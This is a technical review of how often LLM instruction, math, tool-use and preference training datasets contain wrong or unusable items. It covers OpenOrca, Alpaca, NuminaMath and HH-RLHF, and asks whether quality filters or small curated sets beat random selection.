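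The 1.28% is probably an underestimate. Weighting the human results by group size suggests that about 6% or 7% of answers don't deliver what was requested. Much of this estimate depends on only four non-compliant items among the 150 that every pass had cleared, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Glass and Miron don't estimate how complete their list is.

The rate of unanimous non-compliance also varied by source, from 0.14% in the chain-of-thought tasks, whose answers spell out their reasoning, to 2.06% in the reading-comprehension tasks from the T0 collection.

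The judge's instructions were to count an attempt as compliant "even if the answer is wrong or low-quality", so answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would count as compliant. The 0.14% for chain-of-thought tasks therefore does not measure how often the reasoning is wrong.

A non-compliant answer can also be the right one. Many of the flagged items ask about something the accompanying passage doesn't mention, and the answer points this out. Under Glass and Miron's rule, such an answer is non-compliant unless "not enough information" was a listed option. A second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, usually treated these answers as compliant and agreed with only 19.5% of the unanimous non-compliance labels it rechecked.

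Other detectors would have given very different totals. The six existing methods that Glass and Miron tried flagged between 0.1% and 8.9% of the dataset. One common method searches for phrases such as "I cannot", but 81% of the items it flagged were compliant according to all five passes, because such phrases often occur in ordinary answers. It also missed 94% of the items that all five passes had found non-compliant.

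### Wrong answers in mathematics and tool-use data

Newer training sets contain large numbers of mathematics problems with worked solutions or answer keys. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million items in open mathematics datasets to 20 original sources. Chinese school exercises and olympiad problems supplied 44% of the total. A wrong answer in one of these sources can pass into many datasets, so developers who train on several of them may encounter the same mistake repeatedly.

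Much of this material came through NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) attributes considerable noise in NuminaMath's questions and answers to the software used to recognize and extract text from online sources. The paper's filter ran DeepSeek-R1 on each problem up to eight times and kept the problem only if the most common answer matched the answer key. This removes many wrong keys, but it also removes sound problems that DeepSeek-R1 cannot solve, so the number discarded would not give an error rate.

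*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 random problems from a version of NuminaMath with new answers. About 85% of the answers were correct. The original solutions were not trusted, so a mathematics model solved the problems again and a reward model scored each solution. Final answers were kept if the score was high enough, and the 100 problems were drawn from those that passed.

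The implied error rate of 15% comes from a sample of 100, so it has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. At that rate, about 68,000 of the 452,000 problems in the filtered set would have wrong answers, even though filtering had removed nearly half of the original collection. The original answers may be better or worse than these replacements. A majority vote between the original answers and those of two models was less accurate than the reward model.

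Sometimes the problem itself is flawed. For *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025), Shen, Liang and colleagues had five models write 10,000 new problems based on NuminaMath. In early trials, fewer than 30% of the problems from general-purpose models such as GPT-4o were flawed. Mathematics experts later labelled 2,147 problems and found flaws in 848 (39.5%), but the sample deliberately over-represented suspicious problems. The most common flaw, found in 300 problems, was contradictory conditions. Another 171 contained an impossible condition, such as a negative area, and 115 lacked information needed for a solution. The 848 also include 119 problems with errors in language or notation, some of which a reader could still easily understand.

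*MathDebugger* (2025) describes a similar set of 2,000 model-written answers to problems that were themselves sound. Annotators found 163 of 800 answers wrong on the simpler problems (20.4%) and 447 of 1,200 on the harder ones (37.3%). These rates aren't typical either, because the researchers used models of very different ability to get a variety of mistakes and kept wrong answers only if they had a single type of error. Still, a given generator is likely to make more errors on harder problems in ordinary training data too.

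Automatic checks for wrong answers often reject correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) examined about 226,000 model answers that a rule-based program had marked wrong on problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics training set. About 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct, most often because the answer and the key used different words for the same thing. Counting every rejection as a wrong answer would have overstated the number of wrong answers by more than half. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result, with 8 of 20 supposedly wrong answers turning out to be correct. In the dataset it examined, 9.0% of the answer keys omitted at least one valid answer.

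Checking only the final answer can also miss errors in a dataset, because a solution can reach the right result by faulty steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this with artificial grade-school problems whose every step a program can verify. Among a model's correct answers, 0.5% had invalid working on problems that needed 15 operations, and 31.6% did on problems that needed 23. About half of the invalid solutions to the longest problems also passed simpler checks of their form. These rates come from a model trained for the experiment, so they may not apply to public training sets. But a developer who keeps every solution with the right final answer may teach a model some invalid reasoning, especially on long problems.

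Some developers don't check the answers at all. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a series of open reasoning datasets. Verification played a large part in an early version with 114,000 items, but the third version omits it, so any wrong answers that its other filters miss stay in the training data.

Data that teach models to use software tools can also have errors in parameters, the details passed to a tool. If an item asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, for example, the recorded answer must call a weather service with the right city and date. *Quality Matters* (2024) reports that automated checks found parameter errors in more than a third of the items in each of two training sets, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. ToolBench did worse on most measures, possibly because its requests can need up to five calls and the documentation of its real services is sometimes unclear. Some of the flagged errors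 may be false alarms.

### Data that people wrote or assembled

There is less evidence on human-made instruction data. None of these inspections covered Dolly or OpenAssistant, two well-known examples. Most of the findings concern collections that researchers made by adding written instructions to existing datasets. A single instruction in such a collection can apply to thousands of items, so a mistake in it can spoil them all.

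Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for wrong answers in Super-NaturalInstructions by comparing each task before and after its final round of peer review. Reviewers had changed at least one recorded answer in 455 of 1,613 tasks (28%). All the experts agreed for only 17 tasks (1.1%) that at least 90% of the changed answers had been wrong. In one of those 17, the labels were reversed, so a sentence about the Standard & Poor's index and another about the Nasdaq counted as paraphrases.

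The reviewers caught and corrected these errors, so the 1.1% doesn't measure how many remain. It also leaves out tasks with only occasional mistakes. The researchers found similar problems in P3, another collection of this kind, after reading 20 tasks that a detector had ranked as most suspicious. Some answers were empty, and software had cut some requests short, removing the passage they referred to.

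*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) reports that people who did its tasks by following the written instructions were more than 96% accurate. This is good evidence that the instructions were clear, but it doesn't show how many of the dataset's recorded answers were wrong.

Questions about a passage can contain errors no matter who writes them. Cleanlab, which sells error-detection software, gives an example in *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*. The question is which magazine Alex Prager was director of photography for, and the answer given is *The New York Times Magazine*. According to the passage, Kathy Ryan held that job. Cleanlab suspects that the question's writer confused the two names, and the answer repeats the mistake.

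### The measured rates compared

The table gives the year of each inspection and leaves out the samples that researchers had deliberately filled with errors.

| Dataset | Year | How made | What counted | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 2022 | GPT-3 wrote requests and answers | Invalid task, unsuitable input or unacceptable answer | 200 items | 46% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 2022 | text-davinci-002 wrote requests and answers | Unclear instruction, mismatched input or wrong answer | 200 items | 43.5% |
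| Alpaca | 2023 | text-davinci-003 wrote requests and answers | Answer revised mainly for facts, calculations or common sense | 4,912 items | 3.1% |
| Alpaca | 2023 | As above | No usable input, or needs images, video or sound | 6,000 items | About 9% |
| Japanese self-instruction data | 2024 | A model wrote requests and answers | Format violation | 100 items | 6% |
| ToolBench and ToolAlpaca | 2024 | Synthetic requests and tool calls | Parameter error, by automated check | Training sets | Over 33% |
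| Super-NaturalInstructions | 2024 | People adapted existing datasets | At least 90% of the answers changed in review had been wrong | 1,613 tasks | 1.1% of tasks |
| NuminaMath with new answers | 2025 | A model solved existing problems | Wrong final answer | 100 problems | About 15% |
| OpenOrca | 2026 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered existing tasks | Request not fulfilled, by all five judge passes | 4,233,923 items | 1.28% |

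## What quality filters discard and whether fewer examples suffice

The hand review of 6,000 Alpaca items implies an error rate of about 11% under a narrow definition of error. In the same year, a filter called AlpaGasus discarded 82% of Alpaca, and training on the remaining 18% produced a better assistant than training on the full set. The 82% is a discard rate, and most of the discarded answers were probably not false. The result still supported the popular idea that a small set of good examples can replace a large set of mixed quality, though later experiments only partly support it.

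### How AlpaGasus scored Alpaca

Volunteers were already cleaning Alpaca by hand when Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, tried to automate the work. They showed ChatGPT each of the 52,002 requests with its recorded answer, and asked it to rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5 and explain the score. ChatGPT's scores came in half-point steps. They chose a threshold of 4.5 after looking at the distribution of scores, and kept the 9,229 items that reached it.

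Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0 raised the number of items kept to about 39,000 and cut the discard rate from 82% to 25%, with no change to the answers. No score lies between 4.0 and 4.5, so about 30,000 items, more than half of Alpaca, must have scored exactly 4.0.

The 4.5 threshold removed at least two answers in which ChatGPT identified no false statement. ChatGPT gave 4.0 to a comparison of commercial and investment banks, which it described as "mostly accurate" but needing more examples of each bank's services and more about regulation. It also gave 4.0 to an answer about the uses of statistics in economics, which it described as needing more detail.

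A low score is better evidence of a fault, but ChatGPT also gave some low scores by mistake. One request is to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and the recorded answer is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave this answer 2.0 and explained that it had called the banana an animal.

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with another grader, another quality and other datasets:

| Dataset | Filter | Items kept | Discard rate |
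|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | ChatGPT, accuracy of 4.0 or more | About 39,000 | 25% |
| Alpaca | ChatGPT, accuracy of 4.5 or more | 9,229 | 82% |
| Alpaca | Claude 2 as the grader | About 8,000 | 85% |
| Alpaca | ChatGPT, helpfulness instead of accuracy | About 2,000 | 96% |
| Alpaca's requests with answers from GPT-4 | ChatGPT, accuracy of 4.5 or more | 13,721 | 74% |
| Dolly, about 15,000 items that people wrote | ChatGPT, accuracy of 4.5 or more | 2,996 | 80% |

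The first four rows describe the same answers, but the discard rates range from 25% to 96%. If discarded meant false, the fifth row would mean that GPT-4 got three-quarters of Alpaca's mostly simple requests wrong. In Dolly, one request is for at least seven crops grown in California, and the recorded answer lists seven. ChatGPT called the answer accurate but scored it 4.0 because California grows many other crops.

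The hand review limits how many of the discarded answers could have been wrong. An error rate of 11% would mean about 5,700 faulty items in Alpaca, and the 4.5 threshold discarded 42,773. Even if the filter caught every faulty item, about 37,000 of the discarded ones (87%) had no error by that count. With the looser estimate of 21%, the share without errors is still about 74%.

### Whether the filtered data trained a better model

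Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the full and filtered sets, using the same settings. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 730 requests from four test collections, judging each pair in both orders because judge models tend to favor one position. Training on the filtered set gave better results on all four collections. It also gave better results than training on 9,229 items drawn at random from Alpaca, so the gain did not come merely from using less data.

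Human raters agreed with GPT-4 that the filtered model was better, though less strongly than the headline result might suggest. Three participants compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 requests, and the majority decided each result. The filtered model won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times, so it did no better than the original on 97 requests. If the models had been equally good, chance would produce a split as uneven as 63 to 33 less than 1% of the time.

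On benchmarks with fixed answers, the filtered models scored less than one percentage point higher than the models trained on the full set in reasoning, reading and programming. They scored lower on MMLU, at 38.8% against 40.9% for the smaller model and 46.1% against 47.9% for the larger. Some of the discarded examples may have helped with factual questions. The full-set models may also have done better on MMLU because they made the same number of passes through more data, and so received more than five times as much training.

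The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 88% of the items that mentioned common programming languages, leaving 85 of 718. The smaller model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage on seven of 29 skills, including coding.

Two further comparisons suggest that a smaller training set is not always better. The 39,000 items from the lower threshold beat the full set on two test collections but showed no advantage on the other two. Among the high-scoring items, training on all 9,229 worked better than training on 3,000 or 6,000, though about 6,000 were enough to match the original Alpaca model.

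Filtering Dolly gave similar results. GPT-4 rated the models trained on the 2,996 selected items higher than those trained on the full 15,000. Filtering lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by 0.4 points and raised the larger model's by 0.8.

### The case for a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already used only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community websites, wrote 200 themselves and added 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, then trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, also called LIMA, on them. People who compared its answers with those of other assistants on 300 requests rated LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They therefore preferred GPT-4's answer more than half the time. LIMA did better than a model of the same size trained on all of Alpaca.

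Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Tuning then teaches it which style and format to use with people, which might take only a few examples. One of their experiments fits this view well. When LIMA had been tuned only on single exchanges, 45% of its replies in longer conversations were excellent. Adding 30 longer conversations to the tuning data raised that to 76%, although 30 conversations can hold very little new knowledge.

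They also tested quality and quantity separately, on a smaller model. A model trained on 2,000 filtered answers from the question site Stack Exchange scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Enlarging the filtered set up to 16-fold did not improve the score. But most of the filter's rules concerned style. An answer needed at least ten net votes, which may partly reflect accuracy. It also had to be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, avoid the first person and not refer to other answers. ChatGPT assigned the scores, so the half-point gain partly reflects what ChatGPT tends to score highly.

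A thousand general examples do not bring out every ability equally well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama 3 8B models trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. The specialized models did far better on grade-school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts.

In 2025 two groups extended the argument to hard mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept 817 problems that stronger models often failed, balanced across subjects. They collected solutions from official answers, human experts and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and selected those with clear steps and frequent self-checking.

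In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut 59,029 questions to 1,000. They removed failed and badly formatted items, then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models answered correctly. They sampled the remaining questions across 50 fields, favoring those for which Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had written long solutions.

Both groups trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table compares the resulting models with other 32-billion-parameter models on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and MATH-500 (500 problems).

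| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | Ye and colleagues |
| None (the same model) | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | Ye and colleagues |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
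| Random sample of NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | Muennighoff and colleagues |

The s1 model reached 56.7% on AIME when the researchers also extended its reasoning before it answered. The two groups' scores for the untrained model differ by ten points, or about three AIME problems, so small gaps between rows are weak evidence of a real difference.

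The gains over the starting model are too large to be noise. But the models trained on 17,000 and 800,000 examples both did better on AIME, so the gains do not show that 817 or 1,000 examples are as good as any larger set. They also do not isolate the effect of size. The NuminaMath model did worse than its starting model, but it was trained on that collection's own solutions, while LIMO used carefully selected solutions with more self-checking, so the two sets differed in the source, style and accuracy of their solutions as well as the number.

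LIMO's other experiments suggest that results depend on how the solutions are presented and what the base model already knows. Solutions to the same 500 problems were graded on organization, explanation and self-checking, and training on the best gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. The choice of base model mattered even more. Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with weaker pretraining in mathematics and code, reached only 10.0% on AIME after training on the same LIMO data. This supports the view that a few examples can draw out an ability only if the model already has it.

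The fairest comparison for s1 is with other subsets of the same pool. In a test that capped thinking time, the chosen 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME and a random 1,000 scored 36.7%, a difference of four problems. All 59,000 examples scored 53.3%, one problem more than the chosen 1,000. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 13 points in favor of the small set to 20 points in favor of the full one, so the experiment doesn't show which set trains the better model. Training took 7 hours of processor time on the small set and 394 on the full one.

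### Filters against random selection

Showing that a filter works requires comparing it with a random subset, because a random subset might also beat the full dataset. AlpaGasus beat random subsets of Alpaca, of the Alpaca version with GPT-4's answers, and of Dolly, but none of these datasets has more than about 52,000 items. Filters have struggled to beat random subsets of larger and more varied pools.

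*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared six filters with random selection on two pools of data. One was OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million items from 16 sources. The other was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Each filter chose 10,000 items from each pool, and the researchers also drew five random samples of 10,000. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

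| Pool and base model | Five random draws | Six filters | Selection by length | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

The best filter narrowly beat the best random draw in three of the four rows. With six filters and five draws, chance could easily produce that result, and the worst filters scored well below every draw. No filter's advantage was statistically significant, but the test was weak because it pooled scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty. It could have missed a small but consistent gain.

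These results do not directly contradict AlpaGasus. Xia and colleagues left out filters that ask a stronger model for grades, because grading a million items would have cost too much. They tested cheaper methods that use the model's own calculations or the text itself. One of these, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares how hard the model finds the answer to predict with and without the request:

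IFD = L(answer, given the request) / L(answer alone)

Here L is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). A high ratio means that the request hardly helps the model predict the answer, and the filter keeps such items as challenging. But an answer unrelated to its request would also get a high ratio, so the filter can favor this kind of error. In OpenHermes it mostly picked very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens.

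Adding variety helped most of the filters. When Xia and colleagues grouped similar items in OpenHermes and took the highest-scoring ones from each group, a filter that had favored long, hard-to-predict answers gained 3 points on Qwen2 and 5 on Llama 3. A random draw already preserves the pool's variety, which may be why it is hard to beat.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked at a scale closer to real post-training, selecting 326,000 items from a pool of 5.8 million. For four of six filters, models trained on the selected data had a lower average score across seven tests than a model trained on a random sample balanced across the pool's sources. The average was 47.5 with the random sample and 35.7 with IFD.

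One method, RDS+, reached 50.9 and beat balanced random selection at every size tested. With 326,000 items, about 6% of the pool, it matched training on everything, and with over a million it did better. RDS+ selects items that the model represents similarly to a few examples of the tasks in the tests, so it selects for relevance and does not grade answers. When Ivison and colleagues took those examples from a different test, the average barely fell on the first pool but dropped well below random selection on a second one, the unfiltered data behind Tülu 3.

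On that second pool, random samples of 939,000 items averaged about 74.7, compared with 73.3 for the official Tülu 3 mixture of the same size. The official mixture therefore did no better than random selection on these seven tests, though its designers also had other goals.

Results from smaller experiments vary with the setup. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that filters that did well with one dataset, selection size or benchmark could do worse than random sampling with another. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that no method is consistently best when developers select data for a particular task, and that the best methods' advantage shrinks as the selected set grows.

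*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) rated 62,562 reasoning examples on the structure of their working and kept the top 15,607. The prediction, recorded in advance, was that this filtered set would beat a random set of the same size by more than two points. The filtered set scored 69.5 and the random set 69.0, a difference within the noise. The full set of 62,562 also scored 69.5. Smaller sets had seemed better in earlier versions of the data, but those sets had come from different sources.

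Other recent studies found benefits from filtering. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared methods that each selected 10,000 items, with the same training settings. Its own method beat the best alternative by about 1–3% in relative terms. On a noisy pool, it beat training on all the data by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.3 with Qwen2.5. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation.

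Differences between the pools probably explain part of the conflict. Filtering can improve a noisy pool more than one that developers have already screened. In a large, mixed pool, it can also reduce useful variety by repeatedly selecting the same kind of item.

### Length, style and the choice of judge

A simple alternative to a quality filter is to keep the longest answers. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one trained on the 1,000 answers that ChatGPT had scored highest. It also beat a model trained on LIMA's examples, winning 46.3% of comparisons and losing 28.3%.

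ChatGPT had given most of these long answers only 3.5 for accuracy, so even the lower AlpaGasus threshold of 4.0 would have discarded them. Either the scores measured accuracy poorly, or accuracy mattered less for this kind of training than the amount of material in each answer, or both.

GPT-4 is known to favor long answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether this bias explained their result. Using PaLM 2 as the judge produced similar results. The model trained on LIMA's examples wrote answers about as long as the long-answer model's, but still lost to it more often than it won. People who were told to ignore length also preferred the long-answer model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. Length bias therefore isn't the whole explanation, but it could have affected the comparison with the model trained on ChatGPT's top-scoring items, which wrote shorter answers.

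Long answers may contain more for a model to learn. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that the length of a text in Alpaca correlated strongly (0.92) with the number of features it activated. In the table above, selection by length beat every random draw from both pools for Llama 3 but gave Qwen2 no clear advantage.

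Changing only the style of the answers can also improve results. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticize and rewrite the 1,000 long answers, keeping their content but improving their structure and level of detail. Averaged over three base models, models trained on the rewritten set beat those trained on LIMA's examples in 59.9% of comparisons and lost in 20.2%.

This makes the AlpaGasus comparison harder to interpret. ChatGPT, the filter, marked answers down for lack of detail, and the instructions to GPT-4, the judge, listed level of detail among the qualities to rate. Both models came from OpenAI, so they may have shared other biases as well. The human comparison shows that the improvement was not only a product of GPT-4's judging. But the instructions for human raters also asked whether an answer was comprehensive, so people may have been rewarding detail too.

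A filter can beat random selection on one benchmark and lose to it on another. In the experiment by Ivison and colleagues, a model trained on data chosen by IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, while one trained on balanced random data scored 43.2. On SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, the IFD model scored 17.0 and the random-data model scored 87.9.

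### More examples or more passes

In some comparisons, small sets also have the advantage that a model can go through them many times in the same amount of training. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed training at 51,200 updates, each on one example. Olmo 3 7B averaged 17% on three hard tests after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. The researchers drew the 1,600 at random from the larger set, so the examples were no better on average.

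Much of the difference came from the models learning to finish their answers within the length limit, since an unfinished answer scores zero. They finished only 24% of their answers after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Eight passes through 2,500 examples clearly beat one pass through 20,000, with 640 updates in each case.

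Repetition can't explain the AlpaGasus result, since training made the same number of passes over the full and filtered sets. It could explain other cases in which a small set beats a large one of equal quality on the same training budget.

More examples still helped when a good model had written them. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Increasing the examples from 400 to 1,600, with 16 passes through each set, raised the share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0% to 66.6%. When the solutions came from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, increasing the examples from 200 to 800, with 32 passes through each set, lowered that share from 54.0% to 49.5%.

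The best selection also depends on the model being trained. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions to which a model already assigns high probability with ones to which it assigns low probability. The high-probability solutions worked better for a small model or a short training run, but models with 7 or 8 billion parameters eventually gained more from the low-probability ones on most tasks. A filter tuned on a small model could therefore discard examples that would help a larger one.

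Most of these comparisons leave out the computing needed to run the filter. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted selection and training together and found that many powerful methods were almost never the best use of a given amount of computing. Ivison and colleagues did the same for RDS+ and found that its benefit justified the extra computing only when they selected about 326,000 items or more.

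Developers of open models still use large datasets, and Kopiczko and colleagues note that modern recipes use millions of examples. Those models have to handle more languages, subjects and formats than a thousand examples can cover.

### What a gain from filtering shows about errors

When a model trained on a filtered dataset performs better than one trained on a random subset of the same size, the filter has removed items that were less useful on average. Those items may have been false, or they may have been short, repetitive, too easy or irrelevant to the test. To estimate how many were false, someone would have to check random samples of the kept and discarded items against a stated criterion. Chen and colleagues published examples of ChatGPT's scores but no such count of false items for Alpaca.

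Filtering can improve a model's ratings even when the dataset contains no errors. In a hypothetical dataset, every answer is true, but four in five are only one sentence long. A model trained on just the longer answers would write fuller answers, and judges who like detail would prefer it. The filter would have discarded 80% of the examples, though the error rate was zero.

A dataset selected for quality can also contain many wrong solutions and still improve a model. After all the filtering of the s1 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the 1,000 solutions with the reference answers and judged only 53.6% correct, yet training on them nearly doubled the model's AIME score. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly kept the wrong solutions because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The true error rate may be somewhat lower than 46.4%, because they had dropped every question that the Qwen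 models answered correctly. As in hard benchmarks, this tends to keep questions whose reference answers are wrong, and a correct solution to one of those would count as an error.

To test the effect of wrong solutions, Kopiczko and colleagues split the larger Qwen model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo 3 7B on each group separately. After 16 passes through 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and the one trained on right answers scored 37.3%. On GPQA, the science benchmark, they scored 29.3% and 23.4% respectively. On AIME 2025, the model trained on right answers led by less than a point. The wrong answers probably came from harder problems, so the two groups differed in more than correctness. Filtering every wrong answer out of this set would not have clearly improved the model.

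## Error rates in preference data

Estimates of the share of bad labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of about 161,000 preference pairs from Anthropic, range from 2.4% to about 25%. The lowest estimate counts only pairs that a judge model examined and rejected. The highest estimates come from models trained on the same labels and may include many pairs in which neither answer was clearly better.

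### What a label in HH-RLHF records

HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Crowd workers talked with a model and compared two of its answers. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice and picked the more helpful answer, taking accuracy and completeness into account. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. They had no definition of harm, and were supposed to choose based on harmfulness alone.

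Some labels in preference data are plainly wrong. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) give an example of an inverted pair in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. A user who has been drinking asks about driving home, and the preferred answer suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one suggests a bus or an Uber.

Other labels only look wrong. When two responses are about equally good, such as two polite refusals that differ by a few words, the label is close to random and neither choice is an error.

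A label can also be correct for the question raters answered but wrong for how a developer uses it. Suppose two answers explain how to shoplift, and one is vaguer. A rater correctly marks the vaguer one as less harmful, but a developer who treats "preferred" as "safe" will train the model on shoplifting advice. Reversing the label would make this worse, because the developer would then train on the more specific advice.

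### An estimate from the training objective

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) infer that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. They derived this figure using Hölder-DPO, a variant of the training method direct preference optimization (DPO), without having anyone re-judge the pairs.

DPO trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The assistant's own probabilities supply the reward for an answer:

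r = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a fixed starting model)

The constant β sets the strength of the training. Putting the rewards of the two answers into the Bradley–Terry formula gives p, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label.

Ordinary DPO trains the model to fit every label, so pairs whose labels the model gives a low probability strongly influence training. If those labels are wrong, they distort the model. Hölder-DPO multiplies each pair's influence by p^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the label and γ is a setting that the researchers fixed at 2. A pair with a p of 0.9 keeps 81% of its influence, and a pair with a p of 0.1 keeps 1%. By the end of training, a label that contradicts the rest of the data should have a p near zero.

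If the model has ignored the wrong labels, it describes only the remaining share of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore fit a scale factor, ξ, that should equal the share of correct labels. Their formula simplifies to one with three averages over all pairs:

ξ = mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(γ+1))

estimated error rate = 1 − ξ

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and p is 0.9 for 750 of them and zero for the other 250. With γ at 2, ξ is 0.675 × 0.6075 / 0.54675, or 0.75, so the estimated error rate is 25%. This estimate is correct if the 250 pairs with a p of zero are the mislabeled ones.

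The method assumes that wrong labels have a p near zero and that correct ones don't. Near ties break this assumption. Suppose a dataset has no wrong labels, and p is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.5 for the other half, which are toss-ups. The formula still gives an error rate of 13%. It gives zero only when p is the same for every pair, so any variation in the model's confidence adds to the estimate.

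Fujisawa and colleagues checked the estimator on data in which they had reversed a known share of the labels. On short continuations of film reviews, its estimates were accurate up to a true rate of 20% but too low above that, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%. Raising γ to 6 brought that estimate to 41% but lowered the precision of the flags from 93% to 83%. The HH-RLHF estimate used the lower setting, so it could also be too low.

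In a second check, the estimates were nearly perfect on Golden HH, a curated version of the data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. But Golden HH is easier than the original data. GPT-4's answers are usually much better than those from the older models behind HH-RLHF, so there are few near ties for the estimator to get wrong.

The researchers also read some of the HH-RLHF pairs that the method had flagged. Many involved requests that an assistant should refuse, and often both answers supplied the information anyway. The label on such a pair may be unreliable, but reversing it would not make the preferred answer good. Removing the flagged pairs raised the GPT-4-judged win rates of models trained with several methods. As with filters for instruction-tuning data, this gain does not show how many of the removed items were wrong.

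### Reversing the labels that a reward model contradicts

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, arrived at the same 25% with a simpler method. They wanted cleaner reference labels than HH-RLHF provides to test a way of combining judge models with a small amount of human labelling. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, used it to score the same pairs, and reversed the label whenever the rejected answer scored higher.

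This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, or about 40,000. In TL;DR, a set of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, it reversed 20%, or roughly 19,000.

To see whether the reversals helped, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each version of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
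|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| After the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Each win rate comes from about 4,000 requests, so a difference of around two points could be due to chance. The gain on HH-RLHF is well beyond that, unlike the gain on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

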